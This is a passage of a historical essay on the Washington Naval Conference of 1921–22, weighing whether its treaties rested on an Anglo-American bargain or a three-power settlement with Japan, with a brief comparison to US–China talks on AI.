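# Two-power agreements at the centre of multilateral arms control: Washington 1922, the Cold War treaties and US–China talks on AI

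## The Washington treaties and the idea of a two-power core

The Washington Naval Conference met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 and produced the first treaty to put working limits on the battle fleets of the great powers. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed it. The treaty gave Britain and the United States equal allowances of large warships, Japan three-fifths as much, and France and Italy a third as much each. This ranking can be read as a bargain between the two largest naval powers that the other three governments then accepted. Whether this reading is right matters beyond 1922, because the United States and the Soviet Union later drafted arms treaties together and offered them to all other states.

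### The building race of 1916–21

Governments in 1921 measured naval strength in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which were expensive and quickly went out of date. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the report by New Zealand's delegate, attributes part of the expense to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The battle had shown that big ships needed better protection against shells and torpedoes, so every navy wanted new designs, and each new design made rival fleets look outdated.

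The United States began a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) reports that American yards had finished one of the sixteen by November 1921, and that the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. President Woodrow Wilson had asked for still more in 1919. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), his proposal would have added over 50 first-line vessels, and the American fleet would have surpassed the British one. Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, according to an article from the US Naval Institute, and by Salmond's count Japan was building or ready to build fourteen capital ships when the conference opened. Britain was preparing four capital ships, each close to 50,000 tons and costing about £10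 million.

Britain still had the largest fleet, but many of its ships were growing obsolete. The historian Tadashi Nakatani argues in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) that continuing the naval race was the worst outcome for Britain, since the Royal Navy could then finish only third.

The United States and Japan were winning the naval race, but they too had little appetite for it. The American economy had fallen into a deep recession after the war. Senator William Borah of Idaho led congressional opposition to the naval build-up, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and pressed for talks with Britain and Japan, the main competitors. In Tokyo, moderate politicians accepted naval cuts because they feared an arms race would harm the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

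### Who came to Washington

The United States invited more powers than the two Borah had proposed. On 8 July 1921 the State Department sounded out Britain, France, Italy and Japan, according to the American delegation's report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, later told the delegates that President Warren Harding would have liked to invite every power, but that the five chief victors of the war controlled most of the world's armament and could act at once. The United States also invited Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal to a second set of talks, on the Pacific and the Far East. Somogyi and Blanton write that the organisers left Germany out because they thought the Treaty of Versailles had already dealt with German disarmament.

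Nine governments sent delegations, but only five negotiated about ships. The British Empire counted as one of the five, although its delegation included representatives of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. According to Nakatani's article for 1914-1918-online, the United States, Britain and Japan were the only major naval powers left after the war, and they played the decisive part in both sets of talks.

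### Hughes's opening plan

At the first session, on 12 November 1921, Hughes read out a plan that named the ships each navy would give up. The navies would stop all capital-ship building, start no new capital ships for at least ten years, and scrap some older ships.

The United States offered to scrap fifteen new ships, two of them already launched, and fifteen old ones. Britain would abandon its four giant ships, on which it had spent money without yet laying a keel, and dispose of nineteen older ships, some of which it had already scrapped. Japan would cancel eight ships that existed only as plans, scrap seven more that were launched, building or awaiting assembly, and scrap ten old ones. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*, a commentary written in the first days of the talks, gives the tonnage as 845,740 for the United States, 583,375 for Britain and 448,928 for Japan, a total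 of almost 1.9 million tons.

The plan covered only those three navies. Hughes proposed to leave the French and Italian allowances for later in the conference, citing the "extraordinary conditions" that the war had created for their fleets.

The ratio between the navies depended on how the Americans measured strength. Salmond saw three possible measures. A ratio based on each country's need for sea defence would have favoured Britain, with its scattered empire, and one based on wealth would have favoured the United States. Hughes chose existing strength, but counted unfinished ships according to how far construction had gone. This apparently neutral measure favoured the United States, which had the most ships under construction. Counting only ships already at sea, the Japanese delegation at first put the strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. Hughes wanted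 10, 10 and 6. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he told his ambassador in Tokyo that Japan's true share was nearer 5 than 6 when unfinished ships were included, and that the American figure was therefore generous.

The treaty kept Hughes's proposed ratio of 10:10:6, usually written 5:5:3. Britain accepted parity with the United States, and Japan accepted the lower share after hard bargaining.

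### What the three treaties did

Historians call the order that came out of the conference the Washington system. It rested on three treaties, which differed in membership and in how much they required of their signatories.

The Five-Power Treaty of 6 February 1922 set a ceiling on the capital ships that each navy could own once it had replaced its old ones (official text in UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

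| Navy | Ceiling in Hughes's plan (tons) | Ceiling in the treaty (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 |
| France | left for later | 175,000 |
| Italy | left for later | 175,000 |

Some modern accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, present the figures in Hughes's opening plan as the treaty's. The ceilings rose by 5 per cent during the talks, while the ratio stayed the same. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's scrap list, the United States finished two ships that he had offered to scrap, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. By his figures, Britain gave up slightly more than Hughes had asked, and the United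 States and Japan slightly less. France and Italy scrapped nothing at the outset.

The ten-year building holiday also survived, with exceptions. No signatory could lay down a capital ship before 12 November 1931, except that Britain could lay down two, and France and Italy could begin some in 1927 and 1929. The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 16 inches.

Hughes had also wanted ceilings for auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines), but that part of the plan failed. The British delegation asked the conference to abolish the submarine, and when the others refused, Britain would accept no limit on the vessels it used to hunt submarines. Salmond reports the British argument that, on average, nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down at least three thousand anti-submarine craft. The treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not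 the number a navy could build. It did set ceilings for aircraft carriers, in the same 5:5:3 proportion for the top three navies.

One article bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. They agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, though Hawaii was the main American exception. Salmond explains that the purpose was to keep the three at a distance from one another, since a fleet with a well-equipped base near an enemy's coast is much more useful than the same fleet based an ocean away.

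The treaty also affected countries that had no part in it. The five signatories agreed not to build warships for other states larger than the treaty allowed them to build for themselves, and not to sell or give their own warships to foreign navies. A government that wanted a 40,000-ton battleship could no longer order one from a shipyard in any of the five countries.

The Four-Power Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan and France had signed on 13 December 1921, was much looser. Its members promised to respect one another's rights over their Pacific islands, to hold a joint conference if diplomacy could not settle a dispute among them, and to consult if an outsider threatened them. The treaty also ended the Anglo-Japanese Alliance, which the United States disliked, without replacing it with any military obligation. The Netherlands and Portugal also had islands in the region but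 were not members. Each of the four governments sent them a note promising to respect their rights, but they had no seat at the conference that would settle a dispute over their territory.

All nine delegations, including China's, signed the Nine-Power Treaty on China. The other eight powers promised to respect China's independence and territory and to seek no new exclusive privileges there. They kept the privileges they already had, and the treaty required members only to consult if one of them broke it. China had at least negotiated the text, and in separate talks in Washington it recovered the Shantung territory that Japan had taken from Germany in 1914.

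### A two-power core and three tests for it

A two-power core is a prior agreement between two leading states on which a wider treaty is built. The phrase claims more than that two signatories were stronger than the rest, which is true of most arms treaties. It says that the pair's agreement came first and that the treaty depended on it. Three tests separate the stronger claim from the weaker one:

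1. The two settled the main terms before the others did.
2. The others signed terms they would not have chosen.
3. The treaty fails if either of the two withdraws, but survives the loss of any other state.

Records of the negotiations can show the order in which the powers agreed. On 5 December 1921, three weeks into the conference, the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, asked Hughes to let his delegation into the talks on ratios. He feared that the others would settle some principle that would count against France later. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes replied that Britain, the United States and Japan had to fix their ratio first and that nothing could be done unless they did. France was plainly an outside power in those weeks, since it took no part in settling the central terms, though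 it later signed them. But the inner group in Hughes's account has three members. Establishing that there was a two-power core would require evidence that London and Washington had settled matters between themselves before Japan agreed. The opening plan is not such evidence, because one government wrote it and read it to all the delegations at once.

It is harder to show that a state signed unwillingly, since every compromise contains something each party would have left out. France gave a clear sign of unwillingness when its representative, depositing the ratification in August 1923, declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the five powers' maritime interests and could not extend to other classes of ship. But Britain also gave up a lead it had held for generations. Unwillingness supports the idea of a two-power core only where the other signatories moved further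 from their own wishes than the leading pair did, or had less chance to change the text.

The Five-Power Treaty's withdrawal clause gave the leading pair no special status. Any signatory, Italy as much as the United States, could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice. The treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, so notice given before December 1934 would not have ended it any sooner. Japan gave notice that month. This is evidence against a two-power core, but weaker than it seems, because notice from any signatory would have had the same legal effect. Better evidence would be political, namely which departures would have led the remaining governments to abandon limits altogether and which they could have absorbed in a new agreement. Even the weaker signatories mattered politically. Nakatani holds that French and Italian membership was necessary because Britain feared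 being the only European state under limits.

A treaty can pass one of these tests and fail another. It can also have a core of three powers, and the main alternative to the Anglo-American reading of the Washington treaties is that Japan was part of the core too.

The question has returned because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open an official dialogue on artificial intelligence, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. An essay in The National Interest had already related the conference of 1921 to a possible arms race between the two countries. If the new talks ever produce limits on AI, other governments will have to decide whether to adopt rules they did not write. These governments include middle powers, which have real influence but less capability than the leading two, as France did in 1922 and Canada does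 in AI today.

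## The case that Washington was an Anglo-American bargain

On the Anglo-American reading of the conference, each of the two largest naval powers could offer the other what it most wanted. The United States, which had the money to outbuild every rival, gave up its chance of building the strongest navy in the world. Britain, which had the largest fleet and an alliance with Japan, the third naval power, gave up its naval primacy and the alliance. Japan was then without an ally, France could not outbuild anyone, and the remaining work was to set lower limits for the other three navies.

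Few historians say outright that the Washington conference was an Anglo-American bargain. Capistrano (2022), in *Far Eastern questions*, reports that some scholars see an "Anglo-American combine" that imposed a new kind of diplomacy on Japan, and he cites Sakai (1989) as treating the British and American delegations as essentially aligned. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, mentions a group of writers who argue that Britain's policy came from its wish to cooperate with America. Erik Goldstein comes nearest to making the case himself. His chapter in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, calls the conference the first instalment of an "insurance policy" whose benefits came in the Second World War, but it also says that Britain deferred to the United States.

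Other historians of the two navies give less support to the view that Washington was a bargain. B. J. C. McKercher, in the same volume, says that Britain "conceded" parity for domestic reasons. According to Ernest May's foreword, Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* also stressed domestic politics. Christopher Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, argues that the naval treaties let Britain hand over supremacy gracefully while appearing to concede only equality. These three describe a British retreat, so the case for a bargain has to rest more on the documents than on their authority.

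### How Britain came to accept parity

From 1889 British governments followed a two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy should at least equal any two other navies combined, according to *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference*. Christopher Hall dates the standard's end to 1909, when the Admiralty saw that it could not build against Germany and the United States together, while McKercher dates it to 1920–21. By 1920 the Admiralty hoped for no more than a one-power standard, meaning a fleet as large as any other single power's.

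McKercher writes that the Admiralty kept this admission to itself. If so, it was public by March 1921, when Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), told a dinner of naval architects that Britain had twice formally affirmed the one-power standard. According to the New Zealand Times report *Naval Rivalry* (1921), he added that the British and American formulas differed too slightly to quarrel over. Britain had thus declared equality with the United States as its policy eight months before the conference opened.

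Britain would have found it harder to keep up with the Americans. In 1919 the US Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, proposed doubling the building programme of 1916. Christopher Hall calculates that this would have produced a fleet of nearly 800 modern combat ships, compared with about 200 in service at the end of the war. Britain had wartime debts to the United States, high unemployment and a public that had been told the last war would end all wars. In January 1921 Sir Auckland Geddes, the British ambassador in Washington, sent home a newspaper article that he suspected of reflecting Harding's views. It forecast that the American fleet would overtake the British one within three years, and advised the United States to delay negotiations until then.

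The Cabinet responded in March by approving money for four giant capital ships, the first it had ordered since 1916, which Hughes would later ask Britain to abandon. Some officials doubted that the American threat was real. Sir William Tyrrell of the Foreign Office thought that the new American fleet would not be built unless Midwestern voters agreed to pay for it, and that Harding would face the same pressure for cuts as Lloyd George's government. But Winston Churchill, then Colonial Secretary, warned the Cabinet that if the Americans put up the money and persevered, they had a good chance of becoming the strongest naval power in the world.

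Gamble thinks historians have overstated the role of money. In his account, ministers had also lost faith in the battleship, which had disappointed at Jutland and looked vulnerable to submarines, and they ordered an inquiry, independent of the Admiralty, into its future. The two explanations are compatible, since a government short of funds has good reason to doubt an expensive weapon. But if Gamble is right, Britain gave up supremacy in a class of ship that its ministers no longer thought decisive.

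### Looking for a private deal

British leaders tried several times to reach an understanding with the Americans before involving other powers. Eugene Young, an editor at the *New York Times*, described one attempt in a book that United Press Association's *Naval Parleys in 1921* summarised in January 1936. According to Young, Lord Lee asked Adolph Ochs, the newspaper's publisher, to carry a proposal to Washington. The two countries would agree on policing the seas, with the United States perhaps taking the Pacific and Britain the Atlantic, and would therefore limit naval building. Lee used a newspaperman to avoid raising suspicion in Tokyo and Paris. Ochs passed the idea through an intermediary to Edwin Denby, the US Navy Secretary, who sent back a vague and generally unfavourable answer.

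This would clearly have been a two-power core, but the Americans did not take it up. The story was also published only about fifteen years later, by a colleague of Ochs, and it is overstated. Ochs linked the approach to Harding's invitation by saying that Britain had denounced its treaty with Japan shortly before. Britain had not denounced the treaty, and the alliance was still in force when the conference met.

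The next attempt is much better documented. In July 1921 the British government wanted a preliminary conference, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George believed that the American ambassador in London, George Harvey, had agreed to one. Harvey had even suggested Bar Harbor, Maine, as a venue. At a meeting on 25 July, British ministers described the main object as inducing the United States "to make a concession" and abandon its plan for a great navy. Hughes refused to hold a preliminary conference, and it emerged that Harvey had spoken without authority. Britain meanwhile turned down a French request for similar preliminary talks, which shows that London wanted the United States as its partner. But the British planned to discuss the Pacific policy of three powers, including Japan.

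Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the British delegation, tried once more on 11 November, the eve of the conference. He had sailed without written instructions and drafted two treaties on the way, one to replace the Japanese alliance and one on China. According to Goldstein, Hughes received the drafts politely but would only hint that he had something big to announce.

The secrecy of Hughes's naval plan and the British reaction to it are hard to reconcile with a prior Anglo-American agreement. An American admiral ran off the copies himself, and Hughes locked them in his safe. When Hughes read the plan out the next day, Theodore Roosevelt Jr, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, watched the British delegates and wrote in his diary that Lee "turned the several colors of the rainbow". Admiral Chatfield went red and then white.

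Britain nevertheless accepted within three days. Its delegation was divided over the ten-year building holiday. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the navy, thought it impractical and wanted to keep replacing old ships a few at a time. Sir Robert Borden, Canada's delegate and former prime minister, replied that the Americans could win any race and that the public would never forgive a refusal. Michael Fry, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, finds that the ratios caused little controversy at first. The Naval Staff had already noted in October that Britain accepted equality with the United States in the Atlantic. On 15 November Balfour told the conference that Britain accepted the American proposals in spirit and in principle, wording that Borden had helped to choose.

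### What each side gave up

The best evidence for a bargain is that both governments linked naval building to the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Geddes reported in July 1921 that the United States would probably act on naval limits if the powers could agree about the Pacific. In September Lord Curzon, the Foreign Secretary, suggested to Churchill that the Americans might ask Britain to pay the interest on its war debt unless it stopped building warships and dropped its "objectionable association with Japan". When the prime ministers of Britain and the Dominions, the empire's self-governing countries, met that summer, one suggestion was to end the alliance only in return for a naval agreement. Canada's prime minister, Arthur Meighen, called this unsound. He argued that the alliance gave the Americans a reason to build, so ending it would itself make a naval agreement possible.

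Both sides made real sacrifices, but smaller ones than it seemed. The United States scrapped costly unfinished ships, but the lead it gave up existed only in its plans, and Congress might not have funded it. Britain gave up its claim to naval primacy, which its own ministers had already stopped asserting.

Britain also won a larger margin over Japan than its naval advisers had asked for. In October the Naval Staff had recommended that Britain and the United States each have a 3:2 margin over Japan, counted in ships. Applied to tonnage, that ratio would have given Britain 472,500 tons against Japan's eventual 315,000. The treaty gave it 525,000. Gamble adds that Balfour preserved Britain's superiority in cruisers.

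Giving up the alliance with Japan was Britain's larger concession. The alliance had allowed Britain to keep its main fleet near home for most of two decades, and no American promise replaced it. Australia and New Zealand felt the loss most, since they were the parts of the empire nearest to Japan and could not count on American protection.

### The end of the Anglo-Japanese Alliance

Britain and Japan formed their alliance in 1902 and renewed it in 1905 and 1911. During the war Japan removed the German presence from China and the Pacific and guarded British supply routes in the Indian Ocean. At Canada's insistence, the treaty already exempted Britain from joining a Japanese war against the United States. Even so, in June 1921, as the alliance came up for renewal, Hughes told Geddes that he viewed its renewal in any form "with disquietude".

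Balfour warned the Dominion prime ministers that ending the alliance might turn "a faithful friend into a very formidable enemy" when Britain was unprepared to fight one. The Dominions were divided. The prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep the alliance because they feared Japan. Meighen wanted to end it because Canada's safety depended on good relations between Britain and the United States. His government claimed a decisive voice in imperial questions involving the United States. Jan Smuts of South Africa also wanted British policy to rest on a general settlement with the United States.

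Accounts differ on how far Canada succeeded. According to Gamble, the conference ruled out renewing the alliance in the face of American opposition. Fry is more cautious, and the prime ministers' decision supports him. They agreed that the old treaty could not continue unchanged and that an arrangement with both Japan and the United States would be best. But on 27 July Lloyd George confirmed that, if no such arrangement was possible, a modified alliance would stay in force until one of the allies gave a year's notice. Canada had helped to prevent a simple renewal, but whether the alliance ended now depended on the Americans signing an agreement to replace it.

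Balfour's draft, which he meant to satisfy everyone, provided for consultation among the three powers and left Britain and Japan free to revive their military cooperation in self-defence. The Four-Power Treaty kept the consultation but dropped the provision for military cooperation and added France. Capistrano attributes both changes to the need for a text that the US Senate would ratify. By Fry's account, the draft that Hughes produced in December owed more to an amended Japanese proposal than to Balfour's, so it was hardly an Anglo-American text pressed on Tokyo.

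Balfour kept one source of leverage over the Americans. He told his Dominion colleagues that the alliance with Japan would remain in force if the Senate rejected the new treaty, so the senators had a strong reason to ratify it.

The Dominion delegates had almost no part in the drafting, but each needed approval from home before signing. The Dominions did gain something from the treaty. An Australian adviser, E. L. Piesse, believed that his country could expect ten years of peace and might cut its defence spending. He also foresaw that Japan would object to having its home islands covered by the treaty while the American mainland was not. When Japan did object, the powers took the home islands out. This left Australia and New Zealand with a lesser status than Japan, but Piesse thought the bargain was still worth it.

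The word "bargain" suggests a more equal exchange than Britain got. An American naval commentary, reprinted by Teaching American History as *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), argued that Britain had come to Washington hoping to widen the Japanese alliance into a three-way alliance with the United States. It went home with only a promise of consultation. A British memorandum written before the conference had predicted that such a pact, without military clauses, would be "merely a declaration of policy".

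### Working together against France and Japan

Once the conference began, the two delegations cooperated most closely over China, where Capistrano finds that they agreed on every issue. British delegates devised proposals to raise China's customs revenue and to extend equal trading rights to monopoly businesses, but let the Americans present them as their own because the Senate and the Chinese would accept them more readily from Americans. Balfour also joined Hughes in pressing China and Japan to settle their dispute over Shantung, and British delegates helped to write the settlement.

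Capistrano does not think this made the two a bloc. He sees Balfour as a mediator who could reassure Japan because Britain had been its ally for twenty years. Another historian, Ryuji Hattori, goes further and argues that Britain and Japan together made the United States back away from a plan to review existing spheres of influence in China. Capistrano believes Hattori gets parts of the British role wrong. Even so, the British and American delegations did not always side together against the Japanese.

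Britain had its own motive for limiting the French fleet. On 22 November the Cabinet worried that Britain might become the only European power to disarm. Lloyd George sent Balfour estimates that France could field 100 divisions and that its air force could drop 31 tons of bombs a day on London and the south-east. He wanted Balfour to persuade the French to accept a smaller battle fleet, since Britain could be comfortable with naval parity with the United States only if there was no strong navy across the Channel.

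He also wanted the French to do without submarines, and the British looked to Hughes for help. Hughes seemed to favour abolishing the submarine, but his naval advisers defended it as the weapon of small states with long coastlines. The British delegates met on 19 and 20 December to decide how to handle him. Lee and Geddes proposed a public campaign for abolition. They expected to lose, but thought defeat would free Britain to build as many anti-submarine vessels as it liked and make it hard for Hughes to object. Borden, Salmond and the Australian delegate preferred to work with Hughes in private. All of them wanted American support against France, and some were ready to outmanoeuvre the Americans to get it.

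There is even less evidence that Britain and the United States planned together against Japan over the ratio. Both governments wanted a clear margin over the Japanese fleet, and both gained from the figure Hughes proposed, but this does not show that they had agreed to act together. The British Naval Staff had reached its view independently, before anyone in London knew what Hughes would say.

### Two navies that planned to fight each other

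The admirals on both sides would have found the idea of a partnership strange. Christopher Hall shows from the papers of American naval planners in London that in November 1918, days after the armistice, they were already assuming that each fleet would grow "with reference to" the other as a possible enemy. Braisted explains in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that American naval officers wanted parity so that they would be ready to fight Britain in the Atlantic, as well as Japan in the western Pacific. On the British side, Tyrrell compared the American navy lobby to the one that had built the Kaiser's fleet. Borden was appalled to hear Chatfield, whom he liked, say he was willing to fight the United States with an inferior fleet.

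This hostility alone does not refute the idea of a two-power core, because rivals need an arms treaty more than friends do. But it meant that the agreement depended on politicians overruling the admirals who advised them, and went only as far as the politicians could take it.

The bargain stopped at cruisers. Christopher Hall explains that a battle fleet exists mainly to deter another battle fleet, so two countries with roughly equal fleets can both feel safe. But a single raider can threaten trade across a whole ocean and tie down many ships hunting it, so a country that depends on sea trade wants several times as many cruisers as its likely attacker. Equality in cruisers would have left Britain feeling exposed even if the Americans had no hostile intentions.

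The two countries also wanted cruisers for opposite purposes. In wartime Britain relied heavily on blockade, which meant stopping neutral ships bound for the enemy. The United States expected to be neutral in the next European war and wanted its merchants left alone. *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930* (Hall 1990) traces this dispute back to the War of 1812 and describes the 1920s as a time of great-power conflict between the two. The delegates at Washington left the dispute unsettled, and it broke up a naval conference in 1927.

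### Bargain or British concession

The order of events is evidence against a bargain over parity. Britain had adopted the one-power standard before the United States offered anything in return. Hughes refused to negotiate in July and again on 11 November, and Balfour then accepted terms that Britain had not helped write. "British concession" is a better description, though Britain had little left to concede and gained much from the end of a race it could not afford.

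On this evidence, Washington mostly fails the first test for a two-power core. Britain accepted equality with the United States while Japan was still contesting its own share, so the leading pair had settled their relative strength before the wider treaty took shape. But they settled it at the conference, in front of the other powers, and doing so left Japan's place undecided.

"Bargain" better describes the talks on the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The Americans had made clear what they wanted, the British brought a proposal, and each side adjusted its terms. But Britain could not negotiate the alliance away without Japan, whose delegates helped shape the treaty that replaced it. The agreement on ships also depended on Japan. According to the US Naval Institute article, "the essential naval bargain was struck" only when the Americans and the British agreed to Japan's demand for a limit on Pacific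 bases.

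## The case that Washington was a three-power settlement

Britain accepted Hughes's plan within three days, while Japan took a month and set conditions. If Japan had refused, an Anglo-American limit on battleships would have been of little use to either country, because both wanted a margin over the Japanese fleet and no treaty could guarantee one while Japan was free to keep building. On this reading, three powers were at the core of the treaty, and the decisive agreement was the one that Hughes, Balfour and the Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reached in December.

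### Seventy per cent or sixty

The Japanese navy had held since 1907 that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength, and in July 1921 a naval committee in Tokyo told Katō that Japan "absolutely requires" that ratio. Sadao Asada, in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, shows that American planners had reached much the same conclusion. They thought their fleet needed a superiority of at least three to two to cross the Pacific and win. The American advantage would be 1.67 to 1 with Japan at 60 per cent, which is above that threshold, but only 1.43 to 1 with Japan at 70 per cent. On paper, the ten-point difference therefore decided whether an American offensive could succeed.

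Katō ignored the committee. He had designed Japan's building programme himself but no longer thought the country could pay for it. According to The National Interest, the naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget. As early as 1919, Katō told a parliamentary committee that Japan could not compete with the United States. The war had persuaded him that a nation's strength lay in its industry and trade, and that its peacetime fleet should be no larger than these could support. He also saw, according to the National WWII Museum, that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's.

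His chief naval expert at Washington, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, drew the opposite lesson from the same war. He reasoned that the United States could manage with a small fleet in peacetime because it could switch its factories to building warships once fighting began, whereas Japan had to have its ships ready on the first day. He ordered a telegraph officer to send his dissent to the naval staff in Tokyo behind the minister's back. The minister used his own line to the navy ministry to win the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the navy's most revered officer.

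Asada believes the minister decided to accept Hughes's ratio almost as soon as he heard it. If so, the month of bargaining that followed was mainly about what Japan would get in return.

### Katō's price

On 15 November Katō publicly accepted the American plan in principle, subject to "a few modifications". Privately, his delegation told the British that it needed 70 per cent. Naval experts from the three countries then failed to agree on a figure. On 28 November Hughes told Balfour that if Japan kept pressing, he would call a public meeting and announce that the United States would not change the ratio.

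Balfour went to see Katō on 1 December, with Hughes's consent. In the British record used by Capistrano, Katō asked how he could accept 60 per cent without appearing to give in to American pressure. Balfour warned that if the talks failed, the Americans would blame Japan and begin a building programme that neither the British nor the Japanese navy could match, and Japan would also lose the proposed Pacific pact. Katō then said he would drop his objections if the United States agreed to build no more fortifications in the Pacific and if Japan could keep the battleship *Mutsu*.

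Hughes heard these terms the same afternoon and disliked the first. He doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He suggested letting either country build fortifications after giving notice, and letting the other then end the whole naval treaty. Balfour objected that this would make the agreement unstable for every country that signed it.

The three men met on 2 December. Part of the minutes survives in Robert Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, because an official read them aloud to colleagues who were discussing whether to renew the freeze on fortifications. Katō asked the United States to stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave Formosa and some smaller Japanese islands as they were. He said that news of American fortifications alarmed people in Japan, and that he needed something to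 justify the lower ratio at home. Hughes would consider a freeze only if Japan accepted both the ratio and the Four-Power Treaty.

While Katō waited for instructions, other naval business stopped. Capistrano finds that the five-power committee on armaments held two early meetings and then did nothing until the three powers had settled their differences in mid-December. France and Italy were members of that committee but had no part in the decisive talks.

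### The decrypted telegrams

American code-breakers were reading Japanese telegrams during the conference, which has encouraged the view that Hughes won because he knew Japan's negotiating position. Moriyama, in a paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, credits the decrypts with bringing Japan down from 70 per cent to 60. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, they played a smaller part, confirming press reports from Tokyo about what Japan would need to accept the lower ratio.

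The smaller part fits the order of events better. Katō told Balfour his terms on 1 December, and Hughes knew them within hours without help from code-breakers. The telegrams could have been most useful before that, when Hughes had to judge whether a flat refusal of 70 per cent would drive Japan out of the conference. They may have made him firmer about the ratio, but he still had to make concessions to get it.

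### The *Mutsu* and the ships exchanged for it

Hughes's plan had treated the *Mutsu* as unfinished. Katō replied that the navy had practically completed it months earlier, that it had steamed 500 miles under its own power, and that it had entered service two days before the meeting of 2 December. Scrapping it would be very unpopular in Japan.

By 12 December Katō had instructions to give up the claim to 70 per cent if he obtained the freeze and the *Mutsu*. A press cable of 14 December, Papers Past's *Disarmament*, reported that Japan had accepted the ratio unconditionally, though with an earnest plea for the ship. But the British records show that Japan had set two conditions and obtained both.

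Japan's decision to keep one modern battleship upset the balance among all three fleets, so the three powers spent several days rearranging the scrap lists. Japan gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*, instead. Under Article II of the treaty, the United States had to dispose of the *North Dakota* and *Delaware* once it had finished two ships of the *West Virginia* class. Britain, which had no comparable ships under construction, would build two new ships and then dispose of four old ones.

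Balfour disliked this compensation because Britain would have to pay for the new ships. He accepted it on 15 December without waiting for permission from London, fearing that more delay would damage the conference. Japan's insistence on one ship had raised the tonnage ceilings of all three navies and committed Britain to construction it had hoped to avoid.

### Why the freeze was worth more than ten points

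Article XIX, which froze the fortifications, took until 30 January to finish. Balfour had proposed defining the area with a map that protected British and Australian interests in Singapore and the South Pacific. Katō had no technical objection but said domestic politics prevented his government from accepting it. Balfour thought Tokyo wrongly suspected a British trick. Katō redrafted the article to define the area in words, and Balfour and Hughes amended it.

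Japan did not get everything it wanted, but the article stopped the United States from creating a major fleet base at Guam or in the Philippines. Katō had asked for Hawaii to be covered, and the article left it out. Britain's share of the freeze applied only east of the meridian of 110° east, so it did not cover Singapore. The freeze also applied to Japan's own island chains, from the Kuriles in the north to Formosa in the south.

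A fleet loses strength as it travels. Ships break down, run short of fuel or stay behind to guard supplies, and a damaged battleship is out of the campaign unless a dock is within reach. Without a base at Guam, an American fleet would have had to return more than 3,000 nautical miles to Hawaii for major repairs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an American fleet of 525,000 tons would lose 10 per cent of its strength on the way to a battle near Japan if it had forward bases, and 30 per cent if it had none. The results would be as follows.

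| Japan's ratio | American forward bases | American tons in battle | Japanese tons | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | Yes | 472,500 | 315,000 | 1.50 to 1 |
| 70 per cent | Yes | 472,500 | 367,500 | 1.29 to 1 |
| 60 per cent | No | 367,500 | 315,000 | 1.17 to 1 |
| 70 per cent | No | 367,500 | 367,500 | 1.00 to 1 |

Japan is safer with 60 per cent and no American bases nearby than with 70 per cent and them in place. The freeze is worth more to Japan than the extra ten points whenever the lack of bases would reduce the American fleet's strength in battle by more than a seventh.

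Katō Tomosaburō seems to have reasoned in the same way. Asada reports that Katō considered American bases more important than haggling over ratios. John H. Maurer goes further in The National Interest and concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific.

The United States may have given up less than Japan gained. According to Maurer, Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime. At the 1936 meeting, the American navy's chief said his country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called the islands indefensible. Still, Japan could not be sure that every future Congress would refuse to pay. The official who had reviewed the minutes concluded that the United States had agreed to the freeze largely as a concession to Japan.

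### A "Washington system" of three powers

Akira Iriye popularised the term "Washington system" in his book *After Imperialism* (1965). He wanted to explain why Japan, which had expanded by force during the First World War and did so again in the 1930s, relied more on economic cooperation in between. In his view, the United States took the lead at Washington in replacing old alliances and spheres of influence with general agreements. In 1978 Chihiro Hosoya described the system's structure more clearly, with the United States, Britain and Japan cooperating at the top and China in a subordinate place. Asada later described the system's two pillars as naval limitation and political cooperation in East Asia.

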